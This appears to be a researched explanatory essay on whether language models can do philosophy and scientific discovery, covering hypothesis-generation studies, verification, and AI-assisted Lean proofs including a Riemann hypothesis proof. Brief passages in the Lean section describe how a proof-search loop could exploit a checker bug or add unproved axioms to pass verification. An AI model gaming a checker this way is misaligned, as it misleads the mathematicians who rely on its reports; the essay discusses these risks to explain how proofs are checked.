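# Can Current Language Models Do Philosophy and Make Scientific Discoveries?

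## The question and the steps of an inquiry

Large language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They began as programs that continue a piece of text. As of late 2026, researchers use them to suggest hypotheses, write proofs, plan laboratory experiments and criticise philosophical arguments. The companies that build the models credit them with discoveries. Scientists and philosophers disagree about how good this work is and how much of it should be credited to the model.

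That disagreement mixes two questions. The first is whether present models can do open-ended work, where nobody has fixed the answer in advance and often nobody has fixed what would count as success. The second is whether a system that does such work is goal-directed, which means, roughly, how far achieving a goal explains what the system does. Evidence of ability is not yet evidence of goal-directedness, though the two are easy to confuse because a person who spends ten years on a theorem is pursuing a goal. A program that printed a correct proof on request and then stopped might have done the mathematics without pursuing anything. A program could also pursue a goal without discovering anything, for example by spending a week retrying a hopeless hypothesis.

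### Models, agents and scaffolds

A language model takes a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each token that could come next. After "To be or not to", the most likely token is "be". To produce text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the string and runs the model again. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, divide training into two stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's numerical weights, often over trillions of words of text and code, until it predicts well. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In posttraining, developers train it further on example conversations and on answers that people have ranked. For the most advanced models, they add a stage that teaches the model to write out a chain of reasoning before it answers.

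The objective used to train a system doesn't fully describe what the system does. Natural selection favours reproduction, for example, but a full account of human behaviour would have to include abilities such as algebra. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system trained to predict tokens only predicts tokens, and so cannot reason. This inference also overlooks posttraining. Rejecting it doesn't show that models can reason. A high test score may mean only that the questions, or similar ones, appeared in the training text, and a low score may result from a feature of the test unrelated to the ability being tested. To find out what a trained model can do, someone has to test it under controlled conditions or examine its internal workings.

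In engineering, an agent is a language model run in a loop. It acts, for instance by searching a database or running code, receives the result, and acts again to carry out a task that somebody set. The software that makes this possible, called the scaffold, gives the model tools, memory and instructions. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026), a survey of AI in science, contrasts agents with assistants, which respond to one request at a time, but treats the two as points on a continuum, since products sold as research assistants already plan and carry out long searches. An agent in this sense may or may not have goals in the philosopher's sense.

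When a model runs inside a scaffold, crediting the model with a result is a different claim from crediting the whole system. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind program, found new solutions to a problem in combinatorics by pairing a language model with an evaluator that, as Jedlička describes it, filtered out the model's errors and fabrications. The same ambiguity affects test scores. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives coding results for a model and a scaffold together: 59 for Google's Gemini 4 Neon in a scaffold called Antigravity CLI, and 58 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in one called Claude Code. Those two numbers don't show how much the model or the scaffold contributed to either score. Some systems also rely on people. Google's Co-Scientist is a team of agents that propose hypotheses and criticise one another's proposals,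 and human scientists guide it and assess its output. If one of its hypotheses proves right, some of the credit may belong to whoever selected it.

### From the question to the write-up

*Autonomous scientific discovery* (Guo, Di and colleagues, 2026) lists the stages of research that AI systems now link together: understanding the literature, generating hypotheses, planning and running experiments, and analysing the data, with each result informing the next decision. These stages cover the middle of an inquiry. Somebody also has to choose the question at the start, and judge whether the answer matters and write it up at the end. The full steps are therefore choosing a question, proposing answers, checking them, revising, judging significance and writing.

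August Kekulé's work on benzene went through all of these steps. Chemists knew that a benzene molecule contains six carbon atoms and six hydrogen atoms, but they had no satisfactory account of how the atoms fit together. Kekulé proposed that the carbons form a ring, which other chemists could test. If all six positions on the ring are alike, replacing one hydrogen with a different atom should yield a single compound, and replacing two hydrogens with that atom should yield exactly three. Chemists made the compounds and found these numbers. The idea still needed revising because Kekulé had drawn alternating single and double bonds, which, taken literally, predicts a fourth compound that nobody could find. In 1872 he suggested that the bonds keep changing places. The significance of the ring became clear as chemists found it in many other compounds, many of them commercial dyes. Kekulé had published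 in 1865, before most of the tests were done, so the steps need not come in order.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) give a philosophical example in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall. Bob could reply with the trolley problem. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a man into its path for the same result, which suggests that consequences are not all that matters. Or he could object that the theory breaks down when the amounts of wellbeing are infinite. Both are sensible replies to a bare statement of the theory, but checking them means asking whether they apply to what Alice said. If she had restricted her claim to finite cases, the infinity objection would be almost irrelevant, and if she had already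 explained why the theory may conflict with intuition, a brief version of the trolley objection would be weak. She can revise her position in answer to either. Cooper and colleagues also judge the significance of the objections, finding the trolley objection more central to the debate and the infinity objection harder to argue with, but none of these steps establishes whether utilitarianism is true.

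Dividing inquiry into steps is useful because a system may be strong at one step and useless at the next. Guo and colleagues expect people to remain central to framing problems, critical judgement and accountability, while machines explore and execute at scale. Jedlička goes further, arguing that human researchers no longer necessarily supply the main knowledge or creative contribution, and that their part can shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. He still leaves the choice of question to people. Both views are reviewers' assessments of a fast-moving field, not measurements of how people and machines divide the work.

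### Three kinds of checking

Inquiries into benzene and utilitarianism differ at the checking step. That step depends on a verifier, which is anything that can be used to tell a good answer from a bad one.

Computers can check some answers. Lean, a proof assistant, goes through a formal proof step by step and accepts or rejects it, and a set of tests does a rougher version of the same job for software. Other questions have definite answers that take months or years of experiments to find, such as whether a particular chemical causes cancer, an example from Cooper and colleagues. A third kind of question, which they call conceptual, has no realistically accessible ground truth (no known correct answer to score against) and no widely accepted method for resolving it, but people can still make progress on it by considering and debating arguments. Most of their examples come from ethics, free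 will and consciousness. Their example of a non-conceptual question is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved it in November 2026, and Lean's community certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith divides research slightly differently, into three kinds. The first is work that can be scored with a single number. The second is what he calls normal science, where researchers evaluate results with experiments or formal methods. He includes mathematics here because its methods of evaluation are strong and well established. The third is conceptual research, where the central tool is "thinking about it". This grouping makes sense for comparing people's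 track records. For language models, however, there is a good reason to separate mathematics from laboratory science, which is that training can include thousands of automated checks of a formal proof but not thousands of runs of a tissue culture experiment.

That difference in speed affects what models learn to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei observes that a way of checking solutions is also a way of training a model to produce them. The model attempts a task many times, the verifier scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the high scores. Wei concludes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. "Law" is too strong a word, since nobody has quantified this relationship, but the mechanism is real and gives a reason to expect models to be further along in mathematics than in ethics.

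Tasks that lack a quick check should not all be lumped together. The LessWrong post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. One commenter singled out tasks that are merely expensive to verify and expected AI to take those over much sooner than the rest. This seems right, because more money and robots can shorten a queue of experiments but don't help answer the question of free will.

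The three kinds of checking apply to individual questions, and a single project usually involves more than one kind. Cooper and colleagues give the example of combining many people's preferences into one decision. Proof can settle whether a set of axioms for a voting rule is contradictory, but which properties the rule ought to have is a conceptual question. The kind of thinking a question requires also does not determine how its answer can be checked. Einstein's relativity was clearly a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research, because experiment and mathematics could test it. How a question can be checked can also change over time. A forecast has a true answer that is unavailable when people have to act on it, and some early theoretical worries about deceptive AI became testable once models were capable enough for the experiments.

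When nothing can settle a question, people can still tell better arguments from worse ones. Cooper and colleagues base their whole project on the claim that judging an argument in context is easier and less contentious than judging its conclusion. Carlsmith agrees that analytic philosophers have a fair amount of agreement about what counts as good work, but he thinks humanity's record of resolving such questions is weak enough to make human judgement unreliable for grading machines.

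### What would count as a discovery

A verifier can confirm that an answer is correct but not that it was worth having. This was the main worry in *We'll Be Arguing for Years*, a commentary that the American research organisation RAND published in June 2025. Two months earlier, OpenAI had released its models o3 and o4-mini, and its president, Greg Brockman, had said that top scientists credited them with good and useful new ideas. Some working scientists also saw hints of this, while others doubted that attempts to automate discovery would succeed.

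The commentary began with a case that ought to convince everyone, in which a model made an original prediction of an important new phenomenon and a laboratory later confirmed it. The prediction could not have come straight out of the training data, and the experiment would show objectively that it was correct. The cases available at the time did not fit this description. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, had earned its creators a Nobel Prize, but a sceptic could still call it a very powerful calculator applied to a well-understood problem. The author wanted a new concept that a person could understand from an explanation in words and build on, as chemists had built on Kekulé's ring, and had found no example from a language model.

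The author expected people to disagree about even a good candidate. Anyone can produce a correct new result by combining a few known facts into a conclusion that nobody has bothered to write down, but interesting results are rare, and researchers decide what is interesting partly by taste and fashion. So some experts would call a model's idea groundbreaking, others would call it obvious, and outsiders would have no way to choose between them. Credit would also be hard to assign, because a scientist who has passed an idea back and forth with a chatbot for weeks may not be able to say whose it was.

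Parts of the commentary are out of date, such as its remarks that language models could not finish a Pokémon game and were producing no economic value outside programming. Its suggestion that models would succeed first in pure mathematics, because a computer can check the proofs, has held up well. Its point about significance and credit doesn't depend on how strong the models are, and better models have, if anything, made it more pressing.

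### The strongest models in December 2026

Any verdict on what language models can do applies to particular models, and these change quickly. On 28 October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked a Google model first on the company's general index. Within three weeks, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Gemini 4 Neon, released a day later, came third.

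Which model ranks highest depends on the test. Astra led Artificial Analysis's evaluation of scientific research workflows, and Fable led the one on physics reasoning. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields including biology, materials science and chip design, and ranked Astra first overall but rated it poor at software engineering. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that prerelease testing produced, among other results, solutions to two open research problems in black-hole physics. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards.

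When older assessments of language models mislead, they mostly rate the models too low. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. Jedlička reports that leading models often scored below 10% on it in early 2025 and that their successors had passed 40% by June 2026. Newer models have since replaced the ones he names. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a well-known test of scientific reasoning, because models had saturated it, and gave more weight to tests with unpublished questions so that developers could not train towards them. Sceptical evidence also goes out of date. Millière and Buckner cite a 2023 study to illustrate how models stumble on trick questions, such as whether a kilogram of metal outweighs a kilogram of feathers.

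Some weaknesses persist in current models. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guessed 59% of the time when it did not have the answer to a factual question.

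## Proposing hypotheses and choosing which to pursue

A researcher can get a hypothesis from a language model by describing a puzzle in the prompt. The model picks each token at random from several likely ones, so the same prompt can give a different hypothesis on each run, and the researcher can collect thousands of candidates. The model may not have been trained on the relevant papers, so many systems first search the literature and add what they find to the prompt. *Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation. Most candidates are weak or repetitive, so the system or its user then has to rank or filter them.

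Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, describe one such system, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For a given topic, such as ways of prompting models to be more truthful, Claude searched a database, collected up to 120 papers and scored them for relevance and interest. The software then gave Claude a prompt containing ten of the higher-scoring papers, six examples of good ideas and the titles of all its ideas so far, which it was not to repeat. Claude wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic. Another program removed any idea too similar in meaning to an earlier one, which left about 200. New ideas became rarer as the run went on, so a longer run would mostly have added duplicates.

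Si and colleagues ranked the remaining ideas by having Claude compare them in pairs, because it was bad at predicting scores directly. Given pairs of machine-learning conference papers, one accepted and one rejected, Claude picked the accepted paper 71% of the time. They then ran the ideas through five rounds of a Swiss tournament, which pairs ideas with similar scores.

### Hypotheses from scientists' own puzzles

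In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge hypotheses about puzzles the scientists had worked on. They collected 121,640 preprints (papers that authors post online without waiting for peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. OpenAI's model o3-mini extracted the puzzle, the factual background and the authors' hypotheses from each paper. A filter then removed cases where the background gave away the authors' answer. For the remaining cases, 26 models saw only the puzzle and background, and each had to propose as many hypotheses as the authors had. Nineteen were ordinary chat models and seven were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

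Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 (about 6%) took part, and 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Each scientist received five hypotheses about the puzzle in their own paper, including at least two from each type of model. Those who passed a comprehension test rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and from 1 to 7 for how likely they were to study it in a new paper. Respondents resembled non-respondents in age, output, citations and earlier involvement with AI, but people with strong opinions about AI may still have been more likely to reply.

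Average ratings were in the middle of the scale in every field, and slightly lower in the social sciences. The scientists rated only the models' hypotheses and knew that AI had written them, so the ratings don't show whether models propose better or worse hypotheses than people do. To compare models with people, Bao and colleagues analysed the text of the hypotheses.

The largest difference was in null hypotheses, which predict that something has no effect. Every statistical test has a null hypothesis as a formality, but Bao and colleagues counted only those where the researcher expects to find no effect. One of their examples is about whether changing the political content of people's social media feeds over six months affects their feelings about the opposing party. The human authors predicted that it would make no difference, reasoning that hostility between parties rests on stable identities.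 OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted that more content from the other side would reduce hostility. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 predicted that it would reduce hostility among weak partisans but increase it among strong ones.

Human authors proposed a null hypothesis in 0.8% of papers, and every model did so less often. In a check on 10,000 papers, people proposed one in about 1% of cases. Given the puzzle and background, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B proposed nulls most often of the models, at 0.33%, while OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini each proposed one for a single paper in 10,000. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed a null, no model did. Models given the paper's introduction or web access still proposed nulls less often than people. Bao and colleagues suspect the cause is the training text, since scientists seldom publish studies that found no effect. They also compared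 three models with their versions from before posttraining, to test whether that stage caused the shortfall, and found no consistent pattern.

The instructions may explain part of the gap. The prompt told the models to be creative and to propose novel, publishable hypotheses. Since journals prefer positive results, a model that followed this prompt well would tend to avoid predicting no effect. The human authors had also written up finished work, and some may have expected no effect because their preliminary results had shown none.

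Chat models tended to propose similar hypotheses for the same puzzle, while the reasoning models' hypotheses were about as varied as those of human authors. This may mean that newer systems would start repeating ideas later than Si's did. But Bao and colleagues took only one response per model for each paper, so they did not test whether a model keeps producing new hypotheses over thousands of attempts.

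Models also tend to overrate weak ideas. Bao and colleagues gave three models the same rating instructions as the scientists. The scientists gave weak ideas very low marks, but the models rated almost everything in the upper middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores made little difference. The correlation between a model's ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect match. The models also favoured machine-written hypotheses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them an average novelty score of 6.67, compared with 4.36 for the human authors' hypotheses. Most of the models in this study date from 2024 or 2025, so these figures may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

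### From rating ideas to carrying them out

All of those ratings were of ideas that nobody had yet tried. Si's group had already compared ratings of model-written and human ideas, and then checked whether the ratings held up after people carried out the ideas.

In the 2024 experiment, Si and colleagues recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing. Each wrote one research idea on a chosen topic, and the Claude-based system produced one on the same topic. A language model rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style so that reviewers could not easily tell who wrote them. Across 298 reviews by 79 experts, Claude's ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The overall scores were much closer, at 4.85 for Claude's ideas and 4.68 for the human ones.

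The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 researchers came up with theirs specifically for the experiment, and on average they ranked it around the top 43% of all their ideas. The reviewers also agreed with one another only 56% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 of these ideas, 24 from Claude and 19 from people, to other researchers. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the central method. A new group of 58 experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

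| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | Claude's ideas, as proposals | Claude's ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for Claude's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas ended up ahead, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be due to chance. So the experiment is good evidence that Claude's early advantage disappeared, but only weak evidence that its ideas were worse.

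The scores fell because reviewers of the finished papers could see how well the methods worked. Reviewers of the proposals had to guess, and several assumed that the methods would work. One reviewer of a finished paper marked down a Claude idea for making chatbots more empathetic because it hardly improved on a basic prompt that asked for empathy. Reviewers of the finished papers also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that had been easy to overlook in the proposals.

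Some of Claude's proposals were also too ambitious to carry out in three months. One involved recruiting native speakers of several languages to judge a model's answers, which a reviewer praised as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for it. Researchers made this kind of substitution for six of Claude's ideas and none of the human ones, but leaving those six out did not change the result. Careless execution probably doesn't explain the result either, because reviewers rated both groups about equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

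The drop in the novelty score is odd, because running an experiment doesn't change whether anyone had the idea before. The proposals may have sounded more original than they were, or disappointing results may have led the second group of reviewers to lower all their scores. Either way, a novelty score for an untested idea is unreliable. The experiment also covered only techniques for prompting language models, and its ideas came from a model that is now more than two years old.

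### Choosing what to pursue

A system that can produce good hypotheses may still be unable to identify them. In the 2024 experiment, Si chose 49 of Claude's ideas by hand. The automatic ranker had chosen only 17 of these, and his selection scored higher than the ranker's on every measure. The ranker had done well at telling accepted conference papers from rejected ones, but on untested ideas it agreed with the expert reviewers only 53% of the time. The experts agreed with each other only slightly more often, so this task is hard for people too.

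Training can improve a model's choices. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3-14B, on their scientists' ratings. The biology version correctly predicted which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate as more novel 69% of the time. Models without this training that compared two hypotheses directly were right 53% to 61% of the time, and their answers changed when the researchers reworded the question. For comparison, pairs of conference reviewers agree on which of two papers is better 61% of the time, though they judge finished papers rather than one-line hypotheses.

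Predicting what scientists think of a hypothesis is not enough to determine whether it is worth pursuing. In the survey, scientists preferred to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work. Each additional point in a hypothesis's rated probability was associated with a 0.31-point increase in willingness to pursue it, compared with 0.12 points for each additional point in rated novelty. Senior scientists were less willing than junior scientists to pursue the models' hypotheses, even when they rated them as highly. A system that learned to predict these choices would learn the scientists' caution and prejudice as well as their expertise.

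In *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, the philosopher Khosrowi argues that choosing what to investigate needs separate treatment. AlphaFold predicts protein structures that people have decided they want, whereas newer systems suggest what people should want to find out. One, SciMuse, generated 4,400 research ideas for over 100 research group leaders to rate, and its developers then trained models to predict which ideas such leaders would find interesting. Khosrowi has four concerns about handing this part of research over to AI.

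One problem is that predictions can bring about what they predict. Suppose a system forecasts that a material will become a popular topic. Researchers read the forecast and start work on the material, so the forecast comes true whether or not the topic deserved the attention. Developers can reply that influencing research is the point of these tools, and that they can test a system on past discoveries, which it could not have influenced. Khosrowi accepts that such a test is informative, but it mainly shows that the system can find research that people would have done anyway. It doesn't show whether the system would lead them to something better or crowd out good work. Controlled experiments could help, for example by giving the tool to only some research groups.

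He also doubts that these systems predict the right thing. Nobody can directly measure whether an idea is worth pursuing, so developers train them on substitutes such as citations or expert ratings. Citations depend partly on funding and personal connections, so a system that predicts them well must also learn those patterns. One answer is to aim for neglected ideas, as Sourati and Evans did with a system that can suggest hypotheses people are unlikely to reach unaided. But Khosrowi points out that a neglected idea is not necessarily a good one, so recommending it still requires an independent standard of what is worthwhile. This objection is fair, although human funding panels have no agreed standard either.

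Two further concerns are that systems trained on existing research will recombine familiar ideas, and that science will become more uniform if everyone relies on the same few systems. The reasoning models' hypotheses were varied, which counts against the first concern. The second remains, because a field can still narrow if scientists pick the most familiar suggestions from a varied list. Bao and colleagues propose this as an explanation for other evidence that research involving AI has become more concentrated.

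The last concern is that choosing a hypothesis depends on values. Whether to study a rare disease or a common one, for example, is partly a moral and political question. People could set the goals and have the system rank hypotheses that serve them, and Google's Co-Scientist already lets users describe the problem they care about. Khosrowi replies that researchers often discover their goals as they work. Machine-learning researchers, for instance, took up many questions about fairness only after their work had begun to raise them. This is a strong argument against setting every goal in advance and leaving the system to run, but a weaker one against a tool that offers a shortlist to a scientist who is free to ignore it.

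Human researchers also follow fashion, chase citations and overlook good ideas, but Khosrowi argues that a biased system could affect a whole field, while a biased reviewer affects a few dozen proposals. He adds that such faults often seem possible to correct in a machine, at least in principle, and are harder to correct in people. This does not show that models choose worse than people do, but it puts the burden of proof on those who want to automate the choice, and accurate predictions alone will not meet it.

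### How much a novelty rating can establish

Studies in this area measure novelty differently, so a model could do well on one measure and badly on another. In the preprint survey, a hypothesis was novel if it added something to the background that the model had received. Si's reviewers compared ideas with everything they knew, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to argue that an idea was not new. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares collections of ideas rather than single ideas. It examines whether models' ideas as a group are distributed like those in human papers.

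None of them requires the hypothesis to be true. Bao and colleagues' comprehension test asked which of two explanations for poor science results in city schools was more novel. The background had already mentioned class size, so the correct answer was the other explanation, that life in information-dense cities weakens the brain circuits for slow reasoning. That explanation may well be false. In the main survey, the more a model's hypothesis resembled the authors' own, the less novel they found it and the more likely they thought it was to be true.

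There is good evidence that models can propose ideas that specialists regard as new, and in Si's experiment they rated the models' ideas as newer than those researchers produced in ten days. Only testing can show how many of these ideas are right or useful. Testing only the ideas that reviewers liked would miss any rejected ideas that might have worked. Si's second experiment avoided this problem by assigning ideas at random. The correlations between an idea's scores before and after it was carried out were mostly weak, and the Claude ideas that most excited reviewers as proposals tended to excite them less as finished papers.

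## Mathematics and algorithms, where a computer can check the answer

Reviewers of an untested research idea have to guess whether it will work, and they often guess wrong. In mathematics, a computer can often check the idea in minutes or hours, while a laboratory test might take months. Language models have also achieved more in mathematics than in any other field. By late November 2026, they had helped to settle several problems that had been open for decades and one that had been open since 1859.

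### Proposing, checking and revising

Say a program has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. It starts by guessing 90 × 90 and checks the guess with one multiplication, which gives 8,100. That is 49 too high. Lowering one 90 and raising the other by the same amount reduces the product by the square of that amount. Since 49 is 7 squared, the program next tries 83 × 97, which is exactly 8,051. The multiplication alone shows that the answer is right, so nobody has to trust the reasoning that led to it.

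A program that learns nothing from its errors can still succeed by trying many times. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving some lemma (a minor result needed for a larger one) on each independent attempt. The chance that 500 attempts all fail is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%. Without a checker, the user would have 500 attempted proofs, about five of them right, and no way to tell which. A perfect checker would pick out the right ones, but a checker that accepted 1% of wrong proofs would pass about five wrong ones along with the five right ones. In practice, attempts are not independent, and a model that lacks the necessary idea may fail 500 times in the same way.

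Models prove theorems in Lean by a similar loop. The model writes a candidate proof as code, and Lean either accepts it or returns an error message showing where the proof failed and what remains to be proved there. The scaffold adds this message to the prompt, and the model tries again. A long proof consists of many lemmas, so several agents can work on different lemmas at once. They can use one another's results without having to trust them, because Lean checks each proof.

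AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, was an early form of the loop. Like FunSearch before it, AlphaEvolve used language models to write programs instead of proofs. People supplied a way to score the programs, and the system ran each candidate, kept the better ones and put them into later prompts for the models to improve. It found a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. Anyone can check the new method by expanding the algebra. But the scores only compare programs that the system has tried, so they can't rule out a method that needs fewer than 48.

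### What a pass from Lean establishes

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as a proof checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. This test is stricter than a human referee's, but people can still be mistaken about what the code has proved.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, shows how Fermat's Last Theorem could be misstated in Lean. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. If someone writes this in Lean as a claim about all natural numbers, the claim is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would still accept it as a well-formed statement, but would reject any attempted proof. Accidentally leaving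 out the hard cases is more dangerous, because the resulting statement may have a valid proof.

Buzzard therefore asks whether the Lean statement in any such code means the same as the theorem in the paper, whether the code compiles, whether the theorem it proves is the stated one, and whether the proof might be exploiting a bug in Lean. He applied these questions to OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of which came with Lean code. Of 290 theorems with code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers settles Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had not said otherwise. Three papers that had no Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

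A proof can also pass Lean's check without proving the theorem if it adds an axiom, an assumption that Lean accepts without proof. In *Palomar*, Tao (2026) lists added axioms among the things to check before believing an AI-generated proof, and he is helping to run a public registry for proofs that pass these checks.

A separate problem is that Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof, can have bugs. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and several turned up in the kernel and in similar checkers. A loop that makes thousands of attempts and keeps whatever passes might find a bug before it finds a proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he has not seen an AI agent exploit Lean this way unless asked to. He nevertheless built a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

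### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a smooth formula predicts roughly how many there are below any given number. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the errors in this prediction to the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs where the function equals 0. His hypothesis is that all the zeros except some trivial ones lie on a single line in the complex plane (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). If so, the number of primes stays as close to the prediction as possible.

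In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed but made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, and Claude raised this bound to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

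Levent Alpöge's proof with Claude, three months later, took another route. According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it began with an idea from OpenAI's release of 6 October and was complete by 16 November. The proof descends from Sergei Stepanov's argument for an easier version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at each solution, just as (x − 1)³ has a zero repeated three times at x = 1. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. If it has a zero repeated m times at each of N solutions, then N is at most d divided by m, so a larger m gives a tighter limit. Finding m involves differentiating the polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

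Alpöge saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified version of the problem, then guided Claude to a setting in the real problem where the combination might also work. There they considered theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. A chain of these could replace Stepanov's repeated zeros. For a sum over the primes and their powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand lifts. Alpöge singled out this suggestion from tens of Claude's contributions that had left him in awe. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", in an area of mathematics where he says he has little expertise.

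That account comes only from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. But it describes much closer human guidance than most of OpenAI's October results received. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that most of those results came from a single prompt.

The proof ran to more than 250,000 pages when written out as text, so on 20 November Alpöge released only the Lean code, which had about 17 million lines. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it against Buzzard's four questions. The formal statement was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Several checkers, including con-leche, then accepted an exported copy of the proof,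 which malicious code in the original files could not affect.

Individual mathematicians ran their own checks. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files and found that the proof assumed only Lean's three standard axioms. The code also proves the generalized hypothesis, which extends the claim to a family of related functions. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran an independent checker through the full exported proof in under 28 minutes. Both men used Claude to run the checks, but the checking programs determined the results. Rubinstein published his scripts so that anyone can repeat his checks.

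On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. They also posted a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. The theorems were word for word the same, so Rubinstein could test the shorter proof just as strictly, and by the next day six checkers had accepted it. People and models can safely cut and rewrite a proof they only partly understand, because the checker will reject any change that breaks it.

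A rival proof without such code is taking much longer to check. Also on 20 November, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Masullo describes it as far from ready, according to Mowshowitz, and mathematicians are still working through it.

### Multiplication and the Fourier transform

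Anyone can check an algorithm's answer on a particular input by running it, but showing how its running time grows for inputs of every size requires a proof. OpenAI's results on multiplication and the Fourier transform are about how running time grows, so they need proofs.

In *What AI math is like*, Vitalik Buterin (vitalik.eth, 2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, uses 1234 × 5678 to explain the connection between multiplication and the fast Fourier transform. The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes 16 small products, or n² for numbers with n digits. Adding these products by column gives 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32, and carrying the tens gives 7,006,652. The fast Fourier transform converts each number's digits into a new list of values, chosen so that the computer only has to multiply values in matching positions.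 Reversing the transform then gives the same column sums. In this example the computer needs eight products instead of 16, plus the work of the transforms, and the reduction grows quickly for longer numbers.

The usual fast transform takes about n log n steps for n values, where log n is roughly the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that compute the transform and multiply integers in slightly fewer than n log n steps. Most experts had believed that multiplying integers also required at least n log n steps, as the mathematician David Harvey observed that month in a note on the new algorithm.

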